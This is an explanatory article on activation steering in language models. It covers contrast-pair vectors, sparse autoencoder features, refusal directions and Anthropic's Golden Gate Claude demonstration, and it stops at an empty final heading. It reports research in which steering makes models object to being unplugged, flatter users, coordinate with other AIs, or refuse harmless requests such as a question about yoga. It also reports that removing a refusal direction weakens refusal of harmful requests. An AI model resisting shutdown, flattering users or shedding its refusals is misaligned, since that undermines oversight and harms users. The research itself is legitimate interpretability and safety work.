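# How frontier AI labs took up activation steering and recast it as control of personas and features

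## How steering changes a model's behaviour

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's intermediate results while it runs. This can make the text more loving, for example, or preoccupied with weddings, without anyone rewording the request or retraining the model. Researchers working mostly outside the large AI companies developed the technique on openly available models in 2023 and 2024. From 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, published related work and described what they controlled as "features" and "personas".

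### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each time it runs, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write a sentence, it picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs again. Each run passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL, the 2019 OpenAI model used in many early steering experiments, has 48 layers.

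Much steering research relies on a picture of these layers from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first converts each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Earlier layers pass information to later ones through the stream, which does no processing of its own. Parts of each layer also copy information from one token's stream to another's, so the last token's numbers come to depend on the tokens before it. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's list into probabilities for the next token.

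An activation is the list of numbers a model holds for a given token at a given layer. It has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL and can have tens of thousands in large models. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and an outside program can add to it in the same way. What the program adds tends to stay because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it.

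What each layer computes depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed afterwards. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which will continue almost any text with more of the same kind. Post-training adjusts the weights further until the model behaves like an assistant. It uses example conversations and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of answers supply the training signal. Steering changes only the model's activations, not its weights, so the original behaviour returns when steering stops.

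### Why a concept can correspond to a direction

An activation with 1,600 entries is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion in which the entries change together. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode concepts as directions. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that older systems assigned to single words. In an example that *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, "men" minus "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". Adding this difference to either "women" or "queen" changes the gender and leaves most of the rest of the meaning in place.

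Single entries in the list tend to mix concepts, although they would be simpler to work with than directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), another Anthropic paper, describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper suggests superposition as the explanation. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network can store more concepts than it has entries, provided only a few concepts are in use at once.

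Researchers still disagree about how much the linear representation hypothesis claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that claims of linear representation are well defined only for a specific model, location, definition of the feature and dataset, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. A "love direction", then, is a direction found at one layer of one model with one set of texts, and whether it works elsewhere has to be tested.

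### Writing to a direction and reading from it

Steering in its simplest form is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector, and α is a coefficient that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the activation the other way.

A small example with invented numbers shows what the line does, using activations with three entries instead of 1,600. Suppose an affectionate text produces the activation (4, 1, 3) and a matching hostile text produces (1, 1, −1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a steering vector of length 1, v = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

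Suppose the model processes a new sentence and its activation is h = (1, 2, −2). The projection of h onto v measures how far h lies along v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1. On this invented scale, a negative value indicates a lean towards hostility. Steering with α = 3 gives h′ = (2.8, 2, 0.4), whose projection is 0.6 × 2.8 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 2. The projection has risen by exactly α, and the second entry, which played no part in the contrast, is unchanged. The remaining layers then use h′ instead of h.

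Computing the projection without changing h is called reading, or monitoring, and adding to h is called writing, or steering. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, built its programme around this distinction. One of its reading experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. When the researchers ranked the answer options by the probability that Llama 2 Chat 70B gave them, the true option came first 29.9% of the time. When they ranked the options by projection onto a truthfulness direction, without changing the model's computation, the true option came first between 65.9% and 69.8% of the time, depending on which texts they had used to find the direction.

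A direction that works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it, as Zou and colleagues warn, because the projection may track a concept that the later layers never use. They treat reading as evidence of correlation and ask for manipulation, such as adding or removing the direction, before anyone claims a cause. Removing the direction means subtracting the projection itself, which in the invented example changes h to (1.6, 2, −1.2), with a projection of zero. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, supports the warning. It found that measures of how well a vector separates its examples did not predict how well it steered. It also found that a trait's expression rises and then falls as the coefficient α grows.

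### Two ways to find a direction

In the invented example, the direction comes from subtraction. The two texts form a contrast pair, which should differ in only one behaviour because any other difference also ends up in the vector. Using more pairs helps to cancel the incidental differences within each one, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over hundreds. Zou and colleagues mostly take the differences between paired activations and apply principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which data vary most. They report that 5 to 128 example texts are typically enough.

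Subtraction needs someone to name the behaviour beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without one. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, which has a fixed direction and, on each token, a strength. In symbols, the SAE approximates an activation x as

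x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant offset, the d's are the directions and the f's are the strengths. An encoder computes the strengths: for each feature it takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. A decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up. In the invented three-number space, with b at zero, a dictionary of five directions might rewrite (1.8, 2, 2.4) as 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) plus 2 × (0, 1, 0), with the other three features at zero.

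Those zeros come from the training objective, which has two parts:

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The error term trains the SAE to reproduce the activation, and the other term penalises the total strength it uses, weighted by λ. This penalty keeps most strengths at zero on any given token. Without it, the SAE could spread each activation across much of the dictionary, and few entries would mean anything on their own. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

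Bricken and colleagues studied a far smaller model, with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had reported the same approach shortly before, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge it as independent work. The method doesn't label the features, so a researcher or another model has to look at the texts on which a feature is strongest, propose a meaning, and check that changing the feature has the effect that meaning predicts. Bricken and colleagues left open whether a network is really made of such features or whether they are a convenient description after the fact.

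The arithmetic is the same whether v is a feature's direction or the difference in activations between two texts. A contrast pair takes only two runs of the model and gives one direction for a behaviour chosen in advance. An SAE requires a large training run and may reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but these may not include the one a researcher wants.

### Where the technique came from

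The idea of shifting a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, predates today's chatbots. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues trace it to image generators of 2016, in which researchers made a face smile by moving along a "smile" direction. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used separate classifiers to nudge a language model's activations towards a chosen attribute. Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, but they had to find each vector with a separate run of gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used to train networks.

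Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which removed the need for optimisation. The user supplies two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens. The program runs the model on each, records the activations entering a chosen layer and subtracts the second set from the first. It multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the activations at the same layer, near the start of the user's own prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the model steered with the love-minus-hate vector continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

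Turner and colleagues disclose that they printed the most compelling of the first three completions for each vector, so their counts are better evidence of steering's effect. At the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a wedding vector brought wedding-related words into more than 90% of completions, against about 2% without it. Other results were mixed. When LLaMA-3 8B had to continue a negative film review in a positive tone, steering raised its success rate from 41.7% to 66.9% but also raised a measure of disfluency from 6.1 to 15.2. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, steering lowered the same model's toxicity score only from 0.114 to 0.108.

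In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard developed a similar method, after first testing what could be read from a model's activations. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on every attention head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones in TruthfulQA. Attention heads are the components in each layer that move information between tokens. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Li and colleagues then shifted the activations of only the best-scoring heads in the truthful direction, at every token the model generated. This raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

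The examples used to find the steering directions came from the same benchmark that measured the gain in truthfulness, and the improvement was smaller on three benchmarks with different data. Stronger steering also made the model less helpful, since a model can avoid falsehood by declining to answer.

In their 2023 paper, Turner and colleagues describe the Harvard work as independent of theirs and representation engineering as later. Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues, also writing in 2023, both cite Turner. Zou and colleagues distinguish their approach from activation engineering, which adds vectors to a frozen model. They want to study reading and controlling a model's representations together, and they include methods that train the change into the model. By the end of 2023, anyone with an open model could steer it by following published instructions, and the companies had several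 precedents they could cite or omit.

The wording, citations and author lists of the companies' later papers are relevant to three claims about what followed. The first is that the labs borrowed the method, though this has to account for Anthropic's own earlier work on the residual stream and on SAEs. The second is that they redescribed it in terms of simulated characters (the roles a model enacts when it predicts text) rather than shards (a rival term for the influences on decisions that past reinforcement leaves behind). The third is that mentorship programmes and hiring brought the method into the labs.

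## Experiments on open chat models

Turner and colleagues first tried Activation Addition on GPT-2-XL, a base model. Chat models are a harder test because post-training has pushed them towards some behaviours and away from others. In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 Chat, Meta's open assistant, towards and away from seven behaviours. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions in 13 open chat models. In each model, they found a direction that makes it refuse harmless requests.

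### From paired answers to a steering vector

Panickssery and colleagues call their method contrastive activation addition (CAA). Each contrast pair starts from a multiple-choice question with two answers, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer A is to consent and answer B is to refuse. The pair consists of two copies of the question, one ending with the letter A and the other with B, so the texts differ by a single token.

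The model processes both texts, and the program records the activation at the answer letter. The letter is only one token, but its activation can draw on the whole question. To check that the letter commits the model to an answer, Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 7 billion parameters, continue writing after it. In one question about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, a Sikh user asks the assistant which of two statements about the faith it agrees with. After the letter for the flattering answer, the model wrote "As a Sikh, I completely agree", and after the other letter, it wrote that many other spiritual paths exist.

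Subtracting one activation from the other removes what the two texts share, and averaging over all the pairs gives the steering vector:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(qᵢ, pᵢ) − a(qᵢ, nᵢ)]

Here N is the number of pairs, qᵢ is a question, pᵢ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and nᵢ is the other letter. The function a gives the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer.

The difference in activations between a single pair of answers also includes the difference between the letters A and B. Averaging over many pairs cancels this part if the answer showing the behaviour is labelled A about as often as B. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, the points always split by letter. About a third of the way through the layers, they also began to split by behaviour. For refusal in the 7B model, this happened abruptly at layer 10.

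To choose the steering layer, the researchers steered at every layer in turn, with coefficients of 1 and −1, and measured how much the answers to 50 held-out questions per behaviour shifted. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. The multiple-choice results come from the same held-out questions, so they may slightly overstate the effect of steering at the chosen layer.

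The researchers steered the model by adding αv to the activation at the chosen layer for every token after the user's prompt. They first rescaled the vectors for different behaviours to the same length, so that a coefficient of 1 changes the activation by the same amount for each. They kept the coefficients small because both GPT-4 and human readers judged that larger ones made the text worse.

### Results for seven behaviours

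Four of the question sets came from "Advanced AI Risk", a collection that people at Anthropic wrote and Perez and colleagues first used in 2022. They cover corrigibility, coordination with other AI systems, survival instinct, and myopic reward, which means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The sycophancy questions came from two more Anthropic datasets. For hallucination (making things up) and refusal, Panickssery and colleagues generated new questions with GPT-4. Because Anthropic supplied the questions for five of the seven behaviours, and three of the paper's six authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, this experiment on Meta's model was already partly a frontier lab's work.

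The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. The multiple-choice score is the probability the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour. For the open-ended score, the model answers in its own words and GPT-4 rates the behaviour from 0 to 10. Each score is an average over 50 questions.

| Behaviour | Contrast pairs | Multiple choice at −1 / 0 / +1 | Open-ended at −1 / 0 / +1 |
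|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 950 | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
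| Refusal | 408 | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Adding any vector might change a score by disturbing the model, but disturbance alone would tend to move the score in the same direction whether the coefficient is positive or negative. A score that falls at −1 and rises at +1 therefore suggests that the vector affects the behavior itself. Corrigibility, hallucination and survival instinct show this pattern in both the multiple-choice and open-ended tests. Sycophancy shows it only in open-ended answers, because adding and subtracting the vector both lower its multiple-choice score. For refusal, the vector has a large effect on multiple-choice answers, in the expected directions, but none on open-ended ones.

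Panickssery and colleagues write that steering moved all seven behaviours as intended in GPT-4's ratings. At coefficients of 1 and −1, their numbers support this for five. Each score is based on 50 questions, so gaps of a few hundredths on the multiple-choice scale mean little. The label "survival instinct" can mislead, because GPT-4 was instructed to give high marks for accepting shutdown. In the published example, the model accepts being unplugged when the vector is added and objects when the vector is subtracted.

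When a user suggests eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B Chat calls this a great idea if the sycophancy vector is added with a coefficient of 2, but warns about sugar, calories and fat if the vector is subtracted at the same strength.

The vectors also worked outside the layers and models they came from. A vector from layer 13 steered the 7B model when applied at other layers, sometimes more strongly at earlier ones, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Vectors from the Llama 2 base model also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. This suggests that post-training left at least some of these directions largely unchanged.

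### Side effects, system prompts and fine-tuning

Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, to test whether steering damaged general knowledge. They took ten questions from each subject and cut each to two options, so guessing would score 0.50. Llama 2 13B Chat gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. The researchers regard the effect as insignificant, but at the lowest score the model lost almost half of its lead over guessing. This happened when they subtracted the hallucination vector, a change one might have expected to help.

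They also compared steering with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. For corrigibility, the prompt told the model that it was always willing to accept correction or change. The next table gives multiple-choice scores for Llama 2 13B Chat, with the vector at a coefficient of 1.

| Behaviour | Neither | Vector only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
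| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector alone scored higher than the prompt for four of the seven behaviours and lower for three. Adding the vector to the prompt raised the score further for five. The researchers tried several prompts but concede that better ones might exist. That possibility matters most for hallucination, where telling the model that it hallucinated a lot had almost no effect.

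Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a small set of examples, produced higher scores than steering in open-ended answers on five of seven behaviours. After one pass of fine-tuning on the same multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 6.49 for corrigibility, compared with 4.70 with steering and 2.82 with neither. Steering scored higher on myopic reward (4.38 against 3.50) and sycophancy (1.26 against 0.00). The fine-tuned model had not learned the sycophancy task even in its multiple-choice form, where its accuracy was 44%.

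Steering the fine-tuned model raised the score for only three behaviours. For refusal, it lowered the score from 5.34 to 4.42, even though the vector and the training were meant to shift the model's behaviour in the same direction. Panickssery and colleagues had not tuned the training settings, so better settings might widen fine-tuning's lead. Steering took under five minutes on one graphics processor for each vector, while fine-tuning took about ten minutes on two.

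### Why hundreds of pairs work better than one

Activation Addition takes its vector from one pair of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues fault it for working inconsistently across behaviours and depending heavily on the choice of prompts. A little algebra shows why more pairs should help. Suppose the difference for each pair is

dᵢ = s + eᵢ

where s is the part due to the behaviour and eᵢ is an accident of that pair, such as its topic or the length of its answers. The mean of N differences is s plus the mean of the accidents. If the accidents are unrelated to one another, the typical size of their mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With 400 pairs, it is a twentieth of what it would be with one.

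Averaging can't remove an incidental difference that most pairs share. If the corrigible answer is usually also the one that says yes, the steering vector will contain agreement along with corrigibility, however many pairs there are.

Later experiments broadly support this. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) compared CAA with a single-pair vector on Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, using questions like those Perez and colleagues had published. The single-pair vector generalised poorly to those questions. However, its pair consisted of general descriptions of the behaviour, so the two methods used different kinds of text as well as different numbers of pairs. Extra pairs helped CAA less after about 160.

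*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how quickly a steering vector stabilizes as more pairs are averaged. It used the vector from 500 pairs as a reference and compared it with vectors from random subsets of those pairs, drawing 25 subsets at each size from 15 to 150 pairs. Larger subsets generally gave a direction closer to the reference, but the rate of improvement varied considerably between datasets. Some agreement was inevitable because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs.

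*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that adding examples shortened the steering vector, the raw difference between the positive and negative activations, yet improved steering. This is to be expected mathematically, since sampling noise accounts for more of a vector's length when the sample is small. Vectors from small datasets also worked best at lower coefficients, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose.

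Taking the mean is a simple way to use the pairs, and newer methods try to extract more information from them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares its method with CAA. On the benchmark that separates the methods most clearly, its method had a stronger effect than CAA at every level of text quality on all the models tested.

### A direction that makes models refuse

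As in CAA, Arditi and colleagues computed a vector by subtracting activations, but they contrasted harmful and harmless requests before the model had written any reply, whereas CAA contrasts two answers to the same question. They took 128 harmful instructions from published safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca's training data, then subtracted the mean activation for the harmless set from the mean for the harmful set. They did this at every layer for each of the marker tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply, and used a further 32 instructions of each kind to choose the most effective of the resulting vectors.

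Arditi and colleagues extracted a separate refusal vector for each of 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. To test each vector, they added it to the activations at the layer it came from, for every token, and gave the model 100 harmless instructions. The models rarely refused such instructions without steering, but did refuse them with the vector added. For example, Gemma 7B normally listed three physical benefits of yoga when asked, but with the vector added it declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction weakens refusal of harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues conclude from the two results that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

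Arditi and colleagues point out that the effect extended to free text, whereas the refusal vector from CAA had changed only the choice of letter. One plausible reason is that the two methods used different kinds of text. The CAA pairs hold the request fixed, so they isolate the answer the model has given. The instruction sets vary the request and capture the model's state just before it starts a reply. The two studies also differ in their layers, coefficients and test questions, so the comparison can't show whether the texts explain the difference.

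### What one direction shows about mechanism

With the vector added, the model refuses requests that it would otherwise answer. This is evidence of cause, which a probe can't give.

The result leaves open whether refusal has more than one dimension inside the model, because subtracting one average from another always produces one vector. Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, with danger represented as (1, 0) and illegality as (0, 1). If half of the harmful instructions were dangerous, half were illegal and the harmless ones were neither, the subtraction would give (0.5, 0.5). Adding this vector would raise both entries and could trigger refusal through either. An experimenter would see that one direction worked, but not that it combined danger and illegality.

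The meaning of the direction is also uncertain. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" for its effect, and say that it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. They describe their paper as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to extract such a direction. The experiment also doesn't show which parts of the model normally compute the direction, or how later layers use it to produce a refusal.

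### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used gradient descent to search for vectors that control refusal, so the search was free to find directions that an average would miss. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

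r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular to one another and no λ is negative. With two b's, it is the wedge between two arrows at right angles. If the cone is a genuine refusal cone, any direction inside the wedge controls refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions in a cone became weaker, and this happened faster in small models. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions. Qwen 2.5, for example, has 1,536 entries in each activation at 1.5 billion parameters and 5,120 at 14 billion.

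Several perpendicular directions could still control a single mechanism. Changing an activation along one of them leaves its projection onto the others unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that intervening on one refusal direction changed how strongly a perpendicular one appeared in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if intervening on either left the other's presence unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed this stricter test.

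An optimiser might find directions that work when someone intervenes on them but that the model never uses by itself. As a partial check, the researchers showed that changing the prompt alone could alter one of the independent directions. They also trained every direction towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have prevented them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated refusal from the recognition of harm. The researchers took activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token before the reply. At the first position, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, mainly by whether the model would refuse. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second.

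Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore took harmless requests, such as one about killing the lights in a room, and appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. The correct answer was no. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the models' answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no. This supports the idea that "refusal" and "harm" are different directions, at least in the three models tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

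Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request lacks information or asks for something they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to one another than to those for refusals based on missing information or ability. Sampling noise may explain part of the variation, since each direction was computed from as few as 32 prompts of each kind.

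The directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them. They tested 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the benign ones. The other two models behaved similarly. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which barely changed Qwen 7B's refusal rates.

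The style of the refusal did change. A direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it wasn't human, while one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues then examined the models with SAEs and found a small core of features common to all 11 categories, along with many others particular to a topic or style. On this account, each direction combines the common core, which would explain why one vector can switch refusal on, with some of the particular features, which would explain why the vectors differ. Joad and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the models normally use these directions to produce refusals.

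*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) comes closer to the original finding, reporting that the direction for refusing harmful requests is highly consistent across tasks. This is compatible with Joad and colleagues' results, since the directions in their study differed most between safety refusals and refusals on other grounds. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, add that, in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, whether a refusal appears in the reply also depends on a separate direction for the character the model adopts.

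Together, these studies suggest that refusal involves more than "a single direction", although steering along one direction can be enough to induce it.

### Small models and chosen behaviours

There is strong evidence that steering causes changes in behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues got opposite effects on several behaviours by steering in opposite directions, and Arditi and colleagues repeated their result across 13 models from five families. Joad and colleagues also steered with randomly chosen SAE features, which had much weaker and less regular effects than the refusal features. Arbitrary disturbance is therefore a poor explanation for the changes.

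Scale is the more serious limit. Panickssery and colleagues' results come from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* tested CAA at up to 70 billion parameters, and Arditi and colleagues studied models of up to 72 billion, but most of the later corrections to the refusal result, including those from 2026, come from models with fewer than 10 billion. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion or more, and suggest that richer internal mechanisms in those models might separate the directions they found.

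The researchers also picked behaviours that suit the method. CAA needs a behaviour that someone can write as a choice between two answers, and the label on such a choice can easily mislead, as it does with survival instinct. Refusal is even easier to study, because chat models refuse in stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained wording such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A disposition that appears only over a long task, or that takes a different form each time, would be harder to capture in contrasting examples and harder to score.

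Arditi and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for the most advanced proprietary models. Outsiders can't test this because steering requires access to a model's activations while it runs, and the owners of those models don't give the public that access.

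## Turning features up and down inside Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic has that access to its own models. In May 2024, it published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton and colleagues identified features in Claude 3 Sonnet and then fixed some of them at unusual strengths to see what the model would write. Sonnet was a medium-sized commercial model released that March. The experiments used the post-trained version that customers used, not the base model.

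### Three dictionaries for one layer

The researchers trained three SAEs, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. All three used activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where the researchers expected to find abstract concepts. The training text resembled part of Claude's pre-training data. It contained no images and no conversations in Claude's chat format, yet some of the features responded to both.

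Larger SAEs divide concepts more finely. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. But about 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active across a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

The features still covered only part of what the model knew. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Common concepts were much more likely to have a feature than rare ones. The researchers estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion working entries.

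The millions of features were too many for people to read through, so Claude models wrote most of the labels. To test the labels, Claude 3 Opus used them to predict how active a feature would be on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for 100 randomly chosen features than for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

Opus also rated about 1,000 activating examples for each of four features with straightforward meanings, on a scale from irrelevant to a clean match. It rated the examples with the strongest activations as close fits to the labels. These ratings show whether the texts that activate a feature are relevant, but not how many relevant texts fail to activate it, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure.

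### Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature

One of the four features, from the largest SAE, responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and to pictures of it. The researchers clamped this feature to find out whether it also affects what Claude writes.

Clamping starts by splitting the activation into the part the SAE can rebuild and the part it can't:

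x = SAE(x) + error(x)

The encoder computes the strength of every feature. The program replaces one of those strengths with a chosen value, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the edited strengths. The program then adds back the original error, the part of the activation that the SAE didn't capture, and passes the result to the next layer. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but not all of it, so discarding the error would disturb the model even if nobody had changed a feature.

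In an invented example, the SAE approximates an activation of (1.9, 2, 2.4) as 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) plus 2 × (0, 1, 0). The sum is (1.8, 2, 2.4), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0, 0). If the first feature's highest recorded strength is 4, clamping it to twice its maximum means fixing it at 8. The decoder then produces (4.8, 2, 6.4), and adding the error gives (4.9, 2, 6.4).

A single line gives the same result:

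x′ = x + (c − f)d

Here f is the feature's current strength, c is the chosen strength and d is the feature's direction. In the example, c − f is 5, so the activation moves by 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8). Where the feature is inactive, f is zero and clamping adds the vector cd, as ordinary activation steering would. Clamping adds less where the feature is already active.

Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token, usually to between −10 and 10 times the highest strength recorded on the SAE's training data. They typically had to go beyond the normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features are usually active together, whereas clamping changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model's output typically broke down, and it could repeat one token indefinitely.

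When Anthropic clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Asked about its physical form, Claude would normally reply that it was an AI model and had none. With the feature clamped, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…"

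Turning a feature for transit infrastructure up to 5 times its maximum had a milder effect. When a user asked for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street, Claude's advice changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge" (quoted in Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*).

### A public demonstration

In the same week, Anthropic turned up the bridge feature in a version of Claude and made that version available on its website for 24 hours. Its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives some typical answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison reports that he asked for names for a pet pelican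 and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a bridge nor fine-tuned it on new examples, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That description fits the location of the change better than its effects. In *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Mowshowitz (2024) quotes a user who found that the model misread questions as well as drifting towards the bridge, and who wished for a slider to turn the feature down. Anthropic had warned that the model might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways.

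The demonstration let the public talk to a steered commercial model but not choose the feature or its strength. Choosing those required an open model, as in dlouapre's *Eiffel Tower Llama*, a later attempt to reproduce the effect.

### Flattery, secrecy and the assistant

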